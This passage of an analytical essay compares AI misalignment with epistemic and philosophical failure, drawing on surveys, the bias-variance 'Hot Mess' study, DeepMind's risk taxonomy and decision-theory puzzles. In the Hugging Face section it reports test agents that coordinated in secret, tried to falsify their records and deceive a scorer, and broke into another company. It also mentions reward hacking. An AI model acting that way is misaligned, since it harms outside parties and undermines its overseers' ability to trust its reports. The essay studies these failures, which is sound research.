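A comparison also depends on what we count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some outcomes in which humanity survives would be about as bad as extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues widened the question to include AI halving the population or making people very unhappy, the two groups' medians for the period to 2100 were 35% and 7.6%. Their medians for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

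A takeover could leave survivors. Christiano thought most people would die in about half of the takeovers he imagined. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, suggested that AI systems might run the world and leave humans something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps in Australia. A philosophical mistake could leave people comfortable but waste most of the future's value.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare these outcomes with a serious accident from which the world recovers. The first two columns of numbers show how much value each outcome destroys this century and afterwards. The last three show the total loss if the period after this century gets 0%, 50% or 99% of the weight.

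| Outcome | Loss this century | Loss afterwards | Total, far future 0% | Total, far future 50% | Total, far future 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permanent loss of control | 30% | 80% | 30% | 55% | 79.5% |
| Comfortable but wasted future | 0% | 90% | 0% | 45% | 89.1% |
| Recoverable accident | 5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

Someone who ignores the far future would prefer the wasted future to the accident. If the far future gets more than three quarters of the weight, the wasted future is worse than a permanent loss of control. People who mainly care about the far future therefore have much more reason to work on philosophical mistakes than people who mainly care about this century.

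Some serious writers concentrate on people alive today. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) describes a paper in which Nick Bostrom compares building very advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition. His argument is that everyone alive now will die without it, so a high risk of catastrophe could be worth accepting for the chance of much longer lives. On that view, extinction matters because it would kill people alive today, and a mistake that wastes value in the distant future hardly matters.

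Severity also depends on whether people can correct the error later. Suppose a civilisation that could last a million years makes a serious moral mistake, and has a 5% chance each century of noticing and fixing it. On average the mistake lasts 20 centuries, or 0.2% of the future. But if there is also a 1 in 5 chance that the mistake becomes permanent at the start, the expected loss is about 20% of the future. Nearly all the expected harm then comes from the chance of permanence, so preventing irreversible commitments could be almost as good as preventing the mistake.

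Misalignment seems worse than an equally large epistemic failure because a misaligned AI has a reason to resist correction. People who regained control might stop it from achieving its goals. An AI with good aims and a false belief should welcome correction, but it may never get any if nobody recognises the mistake or if it has already made a commitment it cannot undo.

Permanence is hard to judge even for political disasters. A commenter on Young's post imagined AI keeping a single immortal dictator in power. Ten thousand years of reading the classics might conceivably make the dictator a better person, in which case the dystopia would be very long but not permanent. Greaves distinguishes definitions of catastrophe based on the value actually lost from those based on expected value. Such a dictatorship might turn out not to be an existential catastrophe under the first kind of definition,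 but it could be one under the second from the day it began, because the prospects for the future would be so much worse.

Accidents that are recoverable individually may also be harder to recover from when there are many of them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually pass critical thresholds. As an example, Gillian Hadfield told McLean that if AI systems in banking and law could not be relied on to follow social and legal rules, people might stop trusting those institutions, and the economy could collapse. She thought recovery would be hard because nobody has a recipe for rebuilding trust.

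### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Many of McLean's interviewees complained that estimating the probability of an existential disaster was unhelpful, because one could spend a whole career on it when the important thing is that the probability is not zero. A nonzero probability may be enough to justify working on AI safety, but it is not enough to decide which of two possible disasters to work on.

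*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* raises a more technical objection. With AI, researchers disagree about which theory of the danger is right, and current evidence may fit several theories equally well. By contrast, astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth because each new measurement of its orbit narrows the range, so people who started with different guesses end up with similar answers.

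In Bayesian reasoning, we update the odds between two theories by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose one researcher puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a theory that predicts catastrophe over one that predicts safety, and another puts them at 1 to 9. If an uneventful year is equally probable under both theories, the likelihood ratio is 1, and such a year leaves both researchers' odds unchanged.

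New evidence may even increase disagreement. In the post's example, a model discovers many unknown security flaws. One person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while another expects the discovery to prompt governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar split when they asked participants whether the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would make catastrophe more or less likely. Ten said more, eight said less and four said it would make no difference.

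Observers also cannot confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a limited time, because recovery might come later. This is a bigger problem for estimates of epistemic failure than for estimates of extinction. Observers could agree on whether humans were still alive, but to recognise a wasted future they would also have to agree on what makes a future valuable.

Some evidence is still useful despite these arguments. The first argument depends on the rival theories predicting current events equally well, and sometimes they do not. For example, if METR found that AI models could replicate and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The post proposes forecasting nearer events that people with different theories would interpret in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues were already looking for such events, and the ones they found had only a small effect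 on the expected gap, which shows how hard good ones are to find.

Defenders of rough estimates can also reply that funding decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose $1 million would remove 0.1% of the misalignment risk or 1% of the epistemic risk. A funder who wants to do the most good and spends it on misalignment is acting as if the expected loss from misalignment were at least ten times the expected loss from epistemic failures. Writing that assumption down lets other people challenge it.

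But the choice implies only that the ratio is above ten, and provides no evidence for it. A funder who thinks the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 50 has no firm basis for either choice, and might do better to split the money or fund research that would narrow the range.

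## Do the failures seen so far come from wrong aims or from bad reasoning?

The surveys cover epistemic failure so thinly that anyone comparing it with misalignment also has to look at how AI systems already fail. Some researchers measure how consistently models go wrong over many runs of the same task. Others reconstruct single incidents from records the models produced.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

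Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how extremely capable models are likely to fail. They might steadily pursue a goal nobody intended, or they might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To find out which is more common today, the researchers ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

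Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes show no consistent tendency.

Coding tasks show how the sum works. Suppose a program has to pass one test, and we record 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A model that fails in a share p of its runs has an average error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. These are invented failure rates:

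| Share of runs that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Two other versions gave similar results.

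The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems from GitHub, and questions about risks from advanced AI, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, errors were less consistent on the questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers removed the effect of difficulty by dividing each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent, although accuracy was about the same.

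Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspected that a bigger reasoning budget gives a model more chances to notice an error and go back, but they could not check this because companies do not publish how such budgets work.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but became less consistent or stayed about the same on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues described this last trend as noisy.

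They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

Averaging several answers to the same question makes errors more consistent. With E answers, the variance falls to 1/E of its original size while the bias stays the same. This works for exam questions, but usually not for actions that are hard to undo, such as an agent deleting a database.

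Hägele and colleagues predicted from their results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They thought this made it more important to study reward hacking and mistakes in the goals that developers train models towards, compared with goals that a model might develop by itself. They did not recommend moving away from alignment research.

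### A rare failure can still be deliberate

Bias and variance do not correspond to wrong aims and bad reasoning, so the paper does not show that most AI failures are epistemic. The power-grid agent described earlier has good aims, but all of its error is bias, because it never learns that the line is worn and would overload it every time. A model that deliberately sabotages its work in 1 run out of 100 has the wrong aim in that run, but 99% of its error is variance, as the last row of the table shows. Even such rare sabotage is a worry when a single successful attempt could be catastrophic.

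Incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes less erratic. Between the last two rows of the table, incoherence rises from 70% to 99%, while variance falls from 0.21 to about 0.01. More incoherence in a larger model therefore need not mean more accidents. This does not explain the result about length, because accuracy hardly differed between the shorter and longer answers.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. To measure bias, Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known right answer, and they believed none of theirs rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. But misalignment is most likely where developers do reward the wrong thing. They acknowledge this by dividing bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what developers wanted. As models improve, the first gap and the variance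 might both shrink towards zero, leaving the second gap as the main source of error. A very capable model would then fail by consistently doing what it was wrongly trained to do.

Extending the results to future systems also requires a reason to expect the trend to continue. Hägele and colleagues did not test any mechanism, but they offered two considerations. The first is that it is hard to make a complicated system act like an optimiser. The second is that small deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The second is plausible for an agent working alone, but developers have strong reasons to build in correction, since customers want agents that can finish long jobs.

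### Why Google DeepMind's plan sets mistakes aside

Google DeepMind's researchers reached their own view of priorities by asking who, if anyone, has bad intentions. Shah and colleagues divided the dangers into four areas:

- Misuse, where a user tells the AI to cause harm.
- Misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, where the AI causes harm without realising it.
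- Structural risks, where harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" here covers any reason for a harmful output that lies inside the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. For example, a stock-trading AI might sincerely believe its fraudulent trades are legitimate because training rewarded undetected fraud and punished only fraud that was caught. Its fraud would still count as knowing. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

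The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks mainly because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot create. It gives several reasons for leaving out mistakes:

- Without an adversary looking for weak points, ordinary safety engineering works well, and it already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
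- Defences strong enough to stop a hostile human or AI should also stop an accident.
- Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, and many people are already working to make AI more capable.

The last reason is partly about neglectedness. Shah and colleagues also listed precautions, such as keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations, checking each action before it takes effect, and introducing systems gradually, as companies have done with self-driving cars.

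The Hot Mess results cast some doubt on the third reason. More capable models did make fewer errors, as Shah and colleagues would expect, but people will also give them longer and harder jobs, so the number of accidents may not fall. Suppose an agent makes one error in every 1,000 actions and each job takes 1,000 actions. It averages one error per job. If its successor is ten times as reliable but does jobs a hundred times as long, it averages ten errors per job.

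The other two reasons are more convincing. A check on each action can stop a dangerous command whether it came from a plan or from a random slip. Repeated testing also tends to reveal erratic failures, so engineers can work on them. If Hägele and colleagues are right that future failures will resemble industrial accidents, industrial safety methods should be good at preventing them, and the case for a new field of research is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

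But safety engineering depends on recognising a failure when it happens. Shah and colleagues named two areas where mistakes could still cause severe harm. In military use, competition might push countries to deploy AI despite the stakes. In scientific research, an AI might develop a dangerous technology without understanding what it could do. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, whose dangers scientists happened to recognise in advance. Mistakes in ethics or decision theory are even harder to test for, so the argument for setting mistakes aside applies mostly to ordinary errors.

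### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count.

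METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. According to the benchmark's creators, about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

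Within a few hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought an automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The agents therefore spent days trying to trick their way past a check that did not exist. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring. Some broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find out how the scorer worked, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

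### What the agents wanted and what they believed

Early accounts suggested a fairly innocent explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have thought of this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had said that the models acted only to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent.

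METR reached a different conclusion about both the agents' motive and their awareness. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

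METR had better evidence on these points than Hugging Face because it had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Written reasoning can mislead, as Anthropic conceded about its own incidents. But an agent looking for an excuse would be more likely to write that the attack was permitted, so the agents' admissions that it was out of bounds are harder to dismiss.

The belief-correcting test helps to separate the causes. If the agents had known that nobody was checking their methods, they would probably have submitted the flags and had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Their false belief therefore helps to explain why cheating led to an attack on another company. But the belief was about whether they could get away with cheating, so correcting it would have left them just as willing to cheat, and OpenAI might have counted their results as genuine. They apparently had no false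 belief about whether the attack was wanted. The incident is therefore mainly a case of misalignment, made much more damaging by an epistemic failure.

OpenAI came to use similar language. In August it said that the models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as a simple desire for a high score. Agents that had already seen a flag thought they were certain to be disqualified, and called themselves "poisoned". Other agents recruited them, along with some that had little budget left, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances but give the group useful information. Several volunteered. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, they were also mistaken about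 whose instructions counted, and more of the failure would be epistemic. METR's investigation did not cover this question.

The agents also weren't usually trying to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% succeeded in small tests, but in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples the investigators found was an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

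These conclusions are provisional. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, for much of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so their picture may be too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. OpenAI had shut down the main model, so METR could not replay its decisions with different beliefs, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

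### The people running the test

Human judgement failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own technical report, said the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

In METR's timeline, some of these signs came close together. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the shared software store, and on 4 July the agents' activity there caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations, addressed the weakness it had found and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the first agents began communicating again the next day.

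OpenAI had closed one way in, but the agents were still inclined to look for another. If its staff had expected this, they could have kept the agents properly isolated or waited longer. Better human reasoning might have prevented the attack without any change to the model's aims. The earlier comparison of p and q leaves out this kind of benefit.

### Was this a hot mess?

Hägele and colleagues expected that failures on long tasks would not reflect any stable goal. But in the Hugging Face attack, which was a long task, the agents pursued their goal for days. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. If we count joining as the error, incoherence was below 10%.

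However, the incoherence figure depends on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total (an invented number), the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them, and incoherence would be 96.5%. Neither incoherence figure is a proper estimate, because the method requires separate runs of the same task, and these agents had different tasks and influenced one another. But the contrast shows that a model can look erratic across all its runs and still behave very consistently once it reaches a particular situation.

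The message board may also have let agents correct one another, which a single agent working alone cannot do. Agents checked one another's discoveries, handed work over to successors with larger budgets and took on specialised roles. METR thought that together they reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they also argued, duplicated work and sometimes crashed their own runs, and during the period METR studied they never found a general way past the scorer they imagined. They kept pursuing the same aim even though much of their work towards it was muddled. A forecast based on single agents could therefore underestimate how persistently a group will pursue the wrong goal.

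### Do contrived scenarios reveal aims?

Some critics doubt that tests can reveal a model's aims at all. In many well-known experiments, researchers write a story in which the model has conflicting goals or learns that someone is about to replace it, then watch what it does. A model that reasons well can work out how such a story might continue. If it continues the story with deception, the critics argue, the experiment shows only that the model can reason about deception, which it could do without aiming to deceive anyone.

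They add that small changes in wording often change what current models do, which we would not expect if the models had settled goals. An example from Hägele and colleagues supports them. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to an open-ended question about being disconnected, so it would be a mistake to treat one alarming response as the model's real aim.

The objection is weaker when nobody wrote the misbehaviour into the scenario. METR (2025) attributed the reward hacking in its own evaluations to misalignment because the models knew that cheating went against users' intentions and did it anyway. One of them, o3, cheated even when told not to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, found both the message board and their target themselves. No researcher had invented the board or suggested the target.

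A defender of the objection could answer that ExploitGym is itself contrived. It told models to hack, set many of them impossible problems and warned them about how their work would count. Agents might have treated everything that followed as part of the game, especially if they thought they were only being tested. This is a fair reason not to assume that the same model would attack a company while helping someone with a spreadsheet. It is a weaker reason to ignore the case, because companies will also give agents difficult jobs with strict rules, and some of those jobs will turn out to be impossible.

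Experiments can help decide between the two explanations. If the story is responsible, changing it while keeping the same opportunity to cheat should change the behaviour. An aim learned in training should appear across many unrelated stories, including ones that give no hint of hacking. METR's findings from 2025 are some evidence of the second pattern, but they concern the narrow aim of getting a high score by whatever method works.

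The more dangerous kind of misalignment involves goals that reach beyond the current task. Shah and colleagues were most worried about an AI that pursues such a goal over a long period and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They thought flawed training objectives were very common, but they were much less sure that training would produce undesirable long-term goals. In April 2025 they had not yet seen an example of such goals. The Hugging Face agents worked for days and sometimes gave up their own chance of success, but the large projects METR described were all aimed at passing the test. METR was not allowed to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

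The failures observed so far therefore suggest that models are likely to cheat when training rewards it, but they leave the probability of a takeover much less certain. More incidents may not resolve that uncertainty without better investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and, for the most serious ones, to find out what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

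## Could an AI with good intentions still make a catastrophic philosophical mistake?

An AI might follow its instructions, tell the truth and stay within its authority, and still commit people to something terrible because it had reasoned badly about what was worth doing. Such a mistake in ethics or decision theory could be much harder to recognise than the break-in at Hugging Face, which was obviously a failure.

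### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, whom Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has warned about this for years. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will ask AI systems to settle philosophical questions, or will let them make decisions that depend on the answers.
2. Nobody knows how to train an AI to answer these questions well, or how to check its answers.
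3. An AI could therefore be far worse at philosophy than at science and engineering, even if it sincerely tries to do what people want.
4. Some of the decisions will be irreversible, so a wrong answer could do permanent damage.

The questions go well beyond everyday ethics. Dai's own list of problems that he thinks deserve more attention includes:

- the foundations of probability theory and decision theory;
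- whether our choices could affect universes vastly larger than our own;
- how to bargain before working out all the logical consequences of what one knows;
- metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true; and
- metaphilosophy, which studies what makes philosophical reasoning good and how we can recognise progress in it.

An AI could run into philosophical problems during practical work. If it helps to design its successor, it may have to decide how the successor should treat tiny chances of enormous gains. If it advises a government on legal rights for digital minds, it needs a view on which of them can suffer.

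Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows why the answers are hard to check. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the transparent box always adds $1,000.

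Running the experiment would not settle the matter, because defenders of causal decision theory already accept that people who take one box end up richer. They reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

On the fourth step, Dai imagined a future in which people can lock in their values permanently, in the discussion under his essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* Many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology, and an AI that was trying only to do what they asked might help them.

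### Why hands were easier to fix

When Dai wrote the essay, image generators could produce convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. He took this as a warning that AI can be excellent at one task and bad at another that seems closely related. He then compared the reasons hands were difficult for AI with the reasons philosophy might be difficult for it.

| | Hands | Philosophy |
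|---|---|---|
| Good examples are scarce in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the available data is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good examples | Yes | No |
| People can explain what makes an example good | Yes | No |
| People can easily tell whether the AI is improving | Yes | No |

Dai predicted that drawing hands would not be a hard problem for AI in the long run, and he later noted that AI had become much better at it. But some weaknesses remained. When he showed four leading models of the time a picture of hands with eight fingers in total, three counted ten and the other counted twelve.

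The analogy gives reasons to expect a gap in philosophy to last longer, but it does not prove that there will be one. A commenter pointed out an ambiguity in the first row. Good philosophy might exist in the training data but be hard to find, or people might disagree so much about what it is that nobody could assemble a set of examples. Dai was unsure which was true. The first problem would need a lot of careful sorting, while the second would need progress in metaphilosophy. Dai suggested in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by fields such as metaethics.

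### Views that define what a mistake is

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has tried to specify more precisely which philosophical views matter here. He calls them "wisdom concepts", meaning views that affect what makes a decision a catastrophic mistake but that nobody can objectively verify.

He illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an aligned AI that has mastered every subject with objective feedback. One copy gives a precise probability that distant superintelligences make decisions as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first says they have worked well before. But its past successes were all on questions it could check, and it needs a further principle to justify using the same methods on a question it can't check. The two then look up what their developers thought and try to work out what those people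 would have concluded with more reflection, but they don't know what counts as better reflection.

DiGiovanni argues that even if an AI never tries to seize power and performs superbly on every task people can check, it may not start from the philosophical attitudes we would endorse after careful thought. Its attitudes would shape those of its successors, so he doubts that people can leave all such thinking to later AI systems.

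**An AI that counts its counterparts.** One of DiGiovanni's examples involves anthropic reasoning (unrelated to the company Anthropic), which concerns what we should infer from our own existence and position as observers. The best-known puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put a volunteer to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

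An AI might have to decide whether to cooperate with agents it can never meet. According to evidential cooperation in large worlds, a big enough universe contains many distant agents who reason much as we do. If we decide to respect their values, that is evidence that they have decided to respect ours. This is a form of acausal trade, meaning cooperation between parties who cannot affect each other. An AI that accepted the idea would have reason to find out what those agents value.

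Suppose the AI initially thinks a small universe is 99 times as likely as a large one (all numbers here are invented). The small universe would contain 1,000 AIs like it, most of which value happiness. The large one would contain a million, most of which value knowledge. The AI plans to give a tenth of its resources to whichever goal most of its counterparts probably have.

If the AI reasons like a halfer, it doesn't treat its own existence as a reason to favour the large universe, so it gives the resources to happiness. If it reasons like a thirder, it multiplies the odds by the number of AIs in each universe. The odds of 99 to 1 for the small universe become 99 × 1,000 to 1 × 1,000,000, or 99 to 1,000. The large universe is now about 91% likely, so the AI gives the resources to knowledge.

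The AI has the same evidence and the same good intentions in both cases. It might eventually learn more about the size of the universe from telescopes, but not how to treat its own existence as evidence. It also cannot easily avoid the question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that ordinary science needs some anthropic reasoning if the universe is very large, because somebody somewhere will then see every possible experimental result by chance. Knowing that someone saw a result would therefore give us no evidence, so we have to reason from the fact that we saw it ourselves.

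The example assumes that acausal trade makes sense, which is disputed in decision theory. DiGiovanni chose such cases because he knows them best, and he thinks many other decisions would raise similar problems.

**An AI that commits to its wiser self.** Someone who commits to a policy before a negotiation is harder to exploit, but they may commit to a bad policy because they haven't thought of a better one. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice and Bob have to divide some money, and both get nothing if she refuses his offer. Alice is afraid of a stalemate, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20% of the money.

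Alice might have preferred a policy proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to accept unfair offers only some of the time, so that making them isn't profitable. If they are dividing $100 and Bob offers her $30, he keeps $70 if she accepts. If she accepts slightly less than five times in seven, he can expect slightly less than the $50 he would have got from an equal split. Under the commitment she actually made, he can offer her as little as $21.

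A more careful AI might try to protect itself by promising to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. To make the promise precise, it has to define "maximally wise". It might describe a reasoner that has unlimited time but keeps the AI's current list of possible theories, its current way of setting prior probabilities (those assigned before seeing any evidence) and its current view of what kinds of things exist.

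Later the AI comes to believe that its whole approach was mistaken and that rational beliefs need not be probabilities. It no longer thinks in terms of priors, but its promise still binds it to a version of itself that does. It was trying to leave room for wisdom, but it accidentally locked itself into a theory of reasoning.

The obvious remedy is for the AI to make a commitment that allows for changes in its standards of reasoning. It would then need to tell improvements from manipulation or random drift, and philosophers have no agreed way of doing that. The AI could also avoid making commitments for as long as possible, which would be safer unless rivals gained an advantage by committing first.

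### Weak and strong competence

Some philosophical questions are harder to check than others. In an online discussion about the costs of making AI safe, one writer distinguished two kinds of competence. Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a planned AI would deceive its users. A clear framework helps people make better predictions about these questions. Strong philosophical competence covers every philosophical question, including whether it is wrong to deceive people for their own good, and questions in metaethics that seem to have no empirical basis.

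The writer expected AI systems to have some weak competence by the time they approached strong superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This competence would be useful for many tasks, and developers could train for it. For example, they could give an AI only the evidence available before a past discovery and test whether it predicts the result.

Weak competence might also be enough for research on how to build safe successors. Whether an AI will do something that a well-informed version of its user would consider terrible is an empirical question, even if nobody can test it in advance. But the writer did not claim that weak competence would be enough for an AI with final authority over the world. The writer was also still "pretty worried" that strong competence would not arrive by default.

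A commenter in the same discussion estimated a 30 to 40% chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent if developers succeeded at intent alignment but made no special effort on philosophy. Here, "philosophically competent" means not causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence.

Taken literally, this leaves a 60 to 70% chance of catastrophe. In the earlier formula, if q were 65% and the catastrophe destroyed 90% of the future's value, halving q would be worth more than halving p unless p were above about 59%. But the estimate is one commenter's guess, based on Dai's writings, the commenter's own thinking and the fact that OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, improved much more at calculus and chemistry than at writing essays.

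### What tests of models have found

The most thorough attempt so far to measure philosophical reasoning in models is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). Nobody knows the right answers to most philosophical questions, so the paper tests whether models can recognise a good argument. Arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, for instance, can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

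They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Experts gave each critique an overall rating and scored it from 0 to 1 for several qualities, such as how central its target was to the original argument and how successfully it attacked that target. Models then rated the same critiques.

In one text, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0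 and 0.05, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. Cooper and colleagues found this fairly typical of models' mistakes, in that the model reached its verdict without much thought. Showing models worked examples prevented some of these failures, but not all.

The researchers compared models using pairs of critiques of the same text. If the expert rated two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model rated the worse one higher, its error was the difference, 0.7. A correct ordering scored 0, and a tie scored half the difference. Random ratings gave an average error of 0.173. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, at 0.080, while an early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 0.152. Newer and larger models generally did better, which supports the idea that philosophical competence comes with capability.

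Another result points the other way. Many companies now train models to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. It hardly helped them judge arguments:

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
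| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, about 0.02 either way. Cooper and colleagues suspected that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the benefit does not carry over to philosophy. They did not test this explanation, but the result is what we would expect from Dai's argument.

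The researchers also checked how well the experts agreed with one another, using a second measure that averages the differences between two sets of ratings. Three of the experts differed from the main rater by 0.139 to 0.159, while GPT-5 differed from her by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques. GPT-5 was between 28% and 50% further from her than those three experts were. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

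That conclusion needs some caution. One person gave nearly all the ratings used for scoring. AI models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and the long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by recognising writing styles. The ranking also dates from September 2025, so it excludes models released since.

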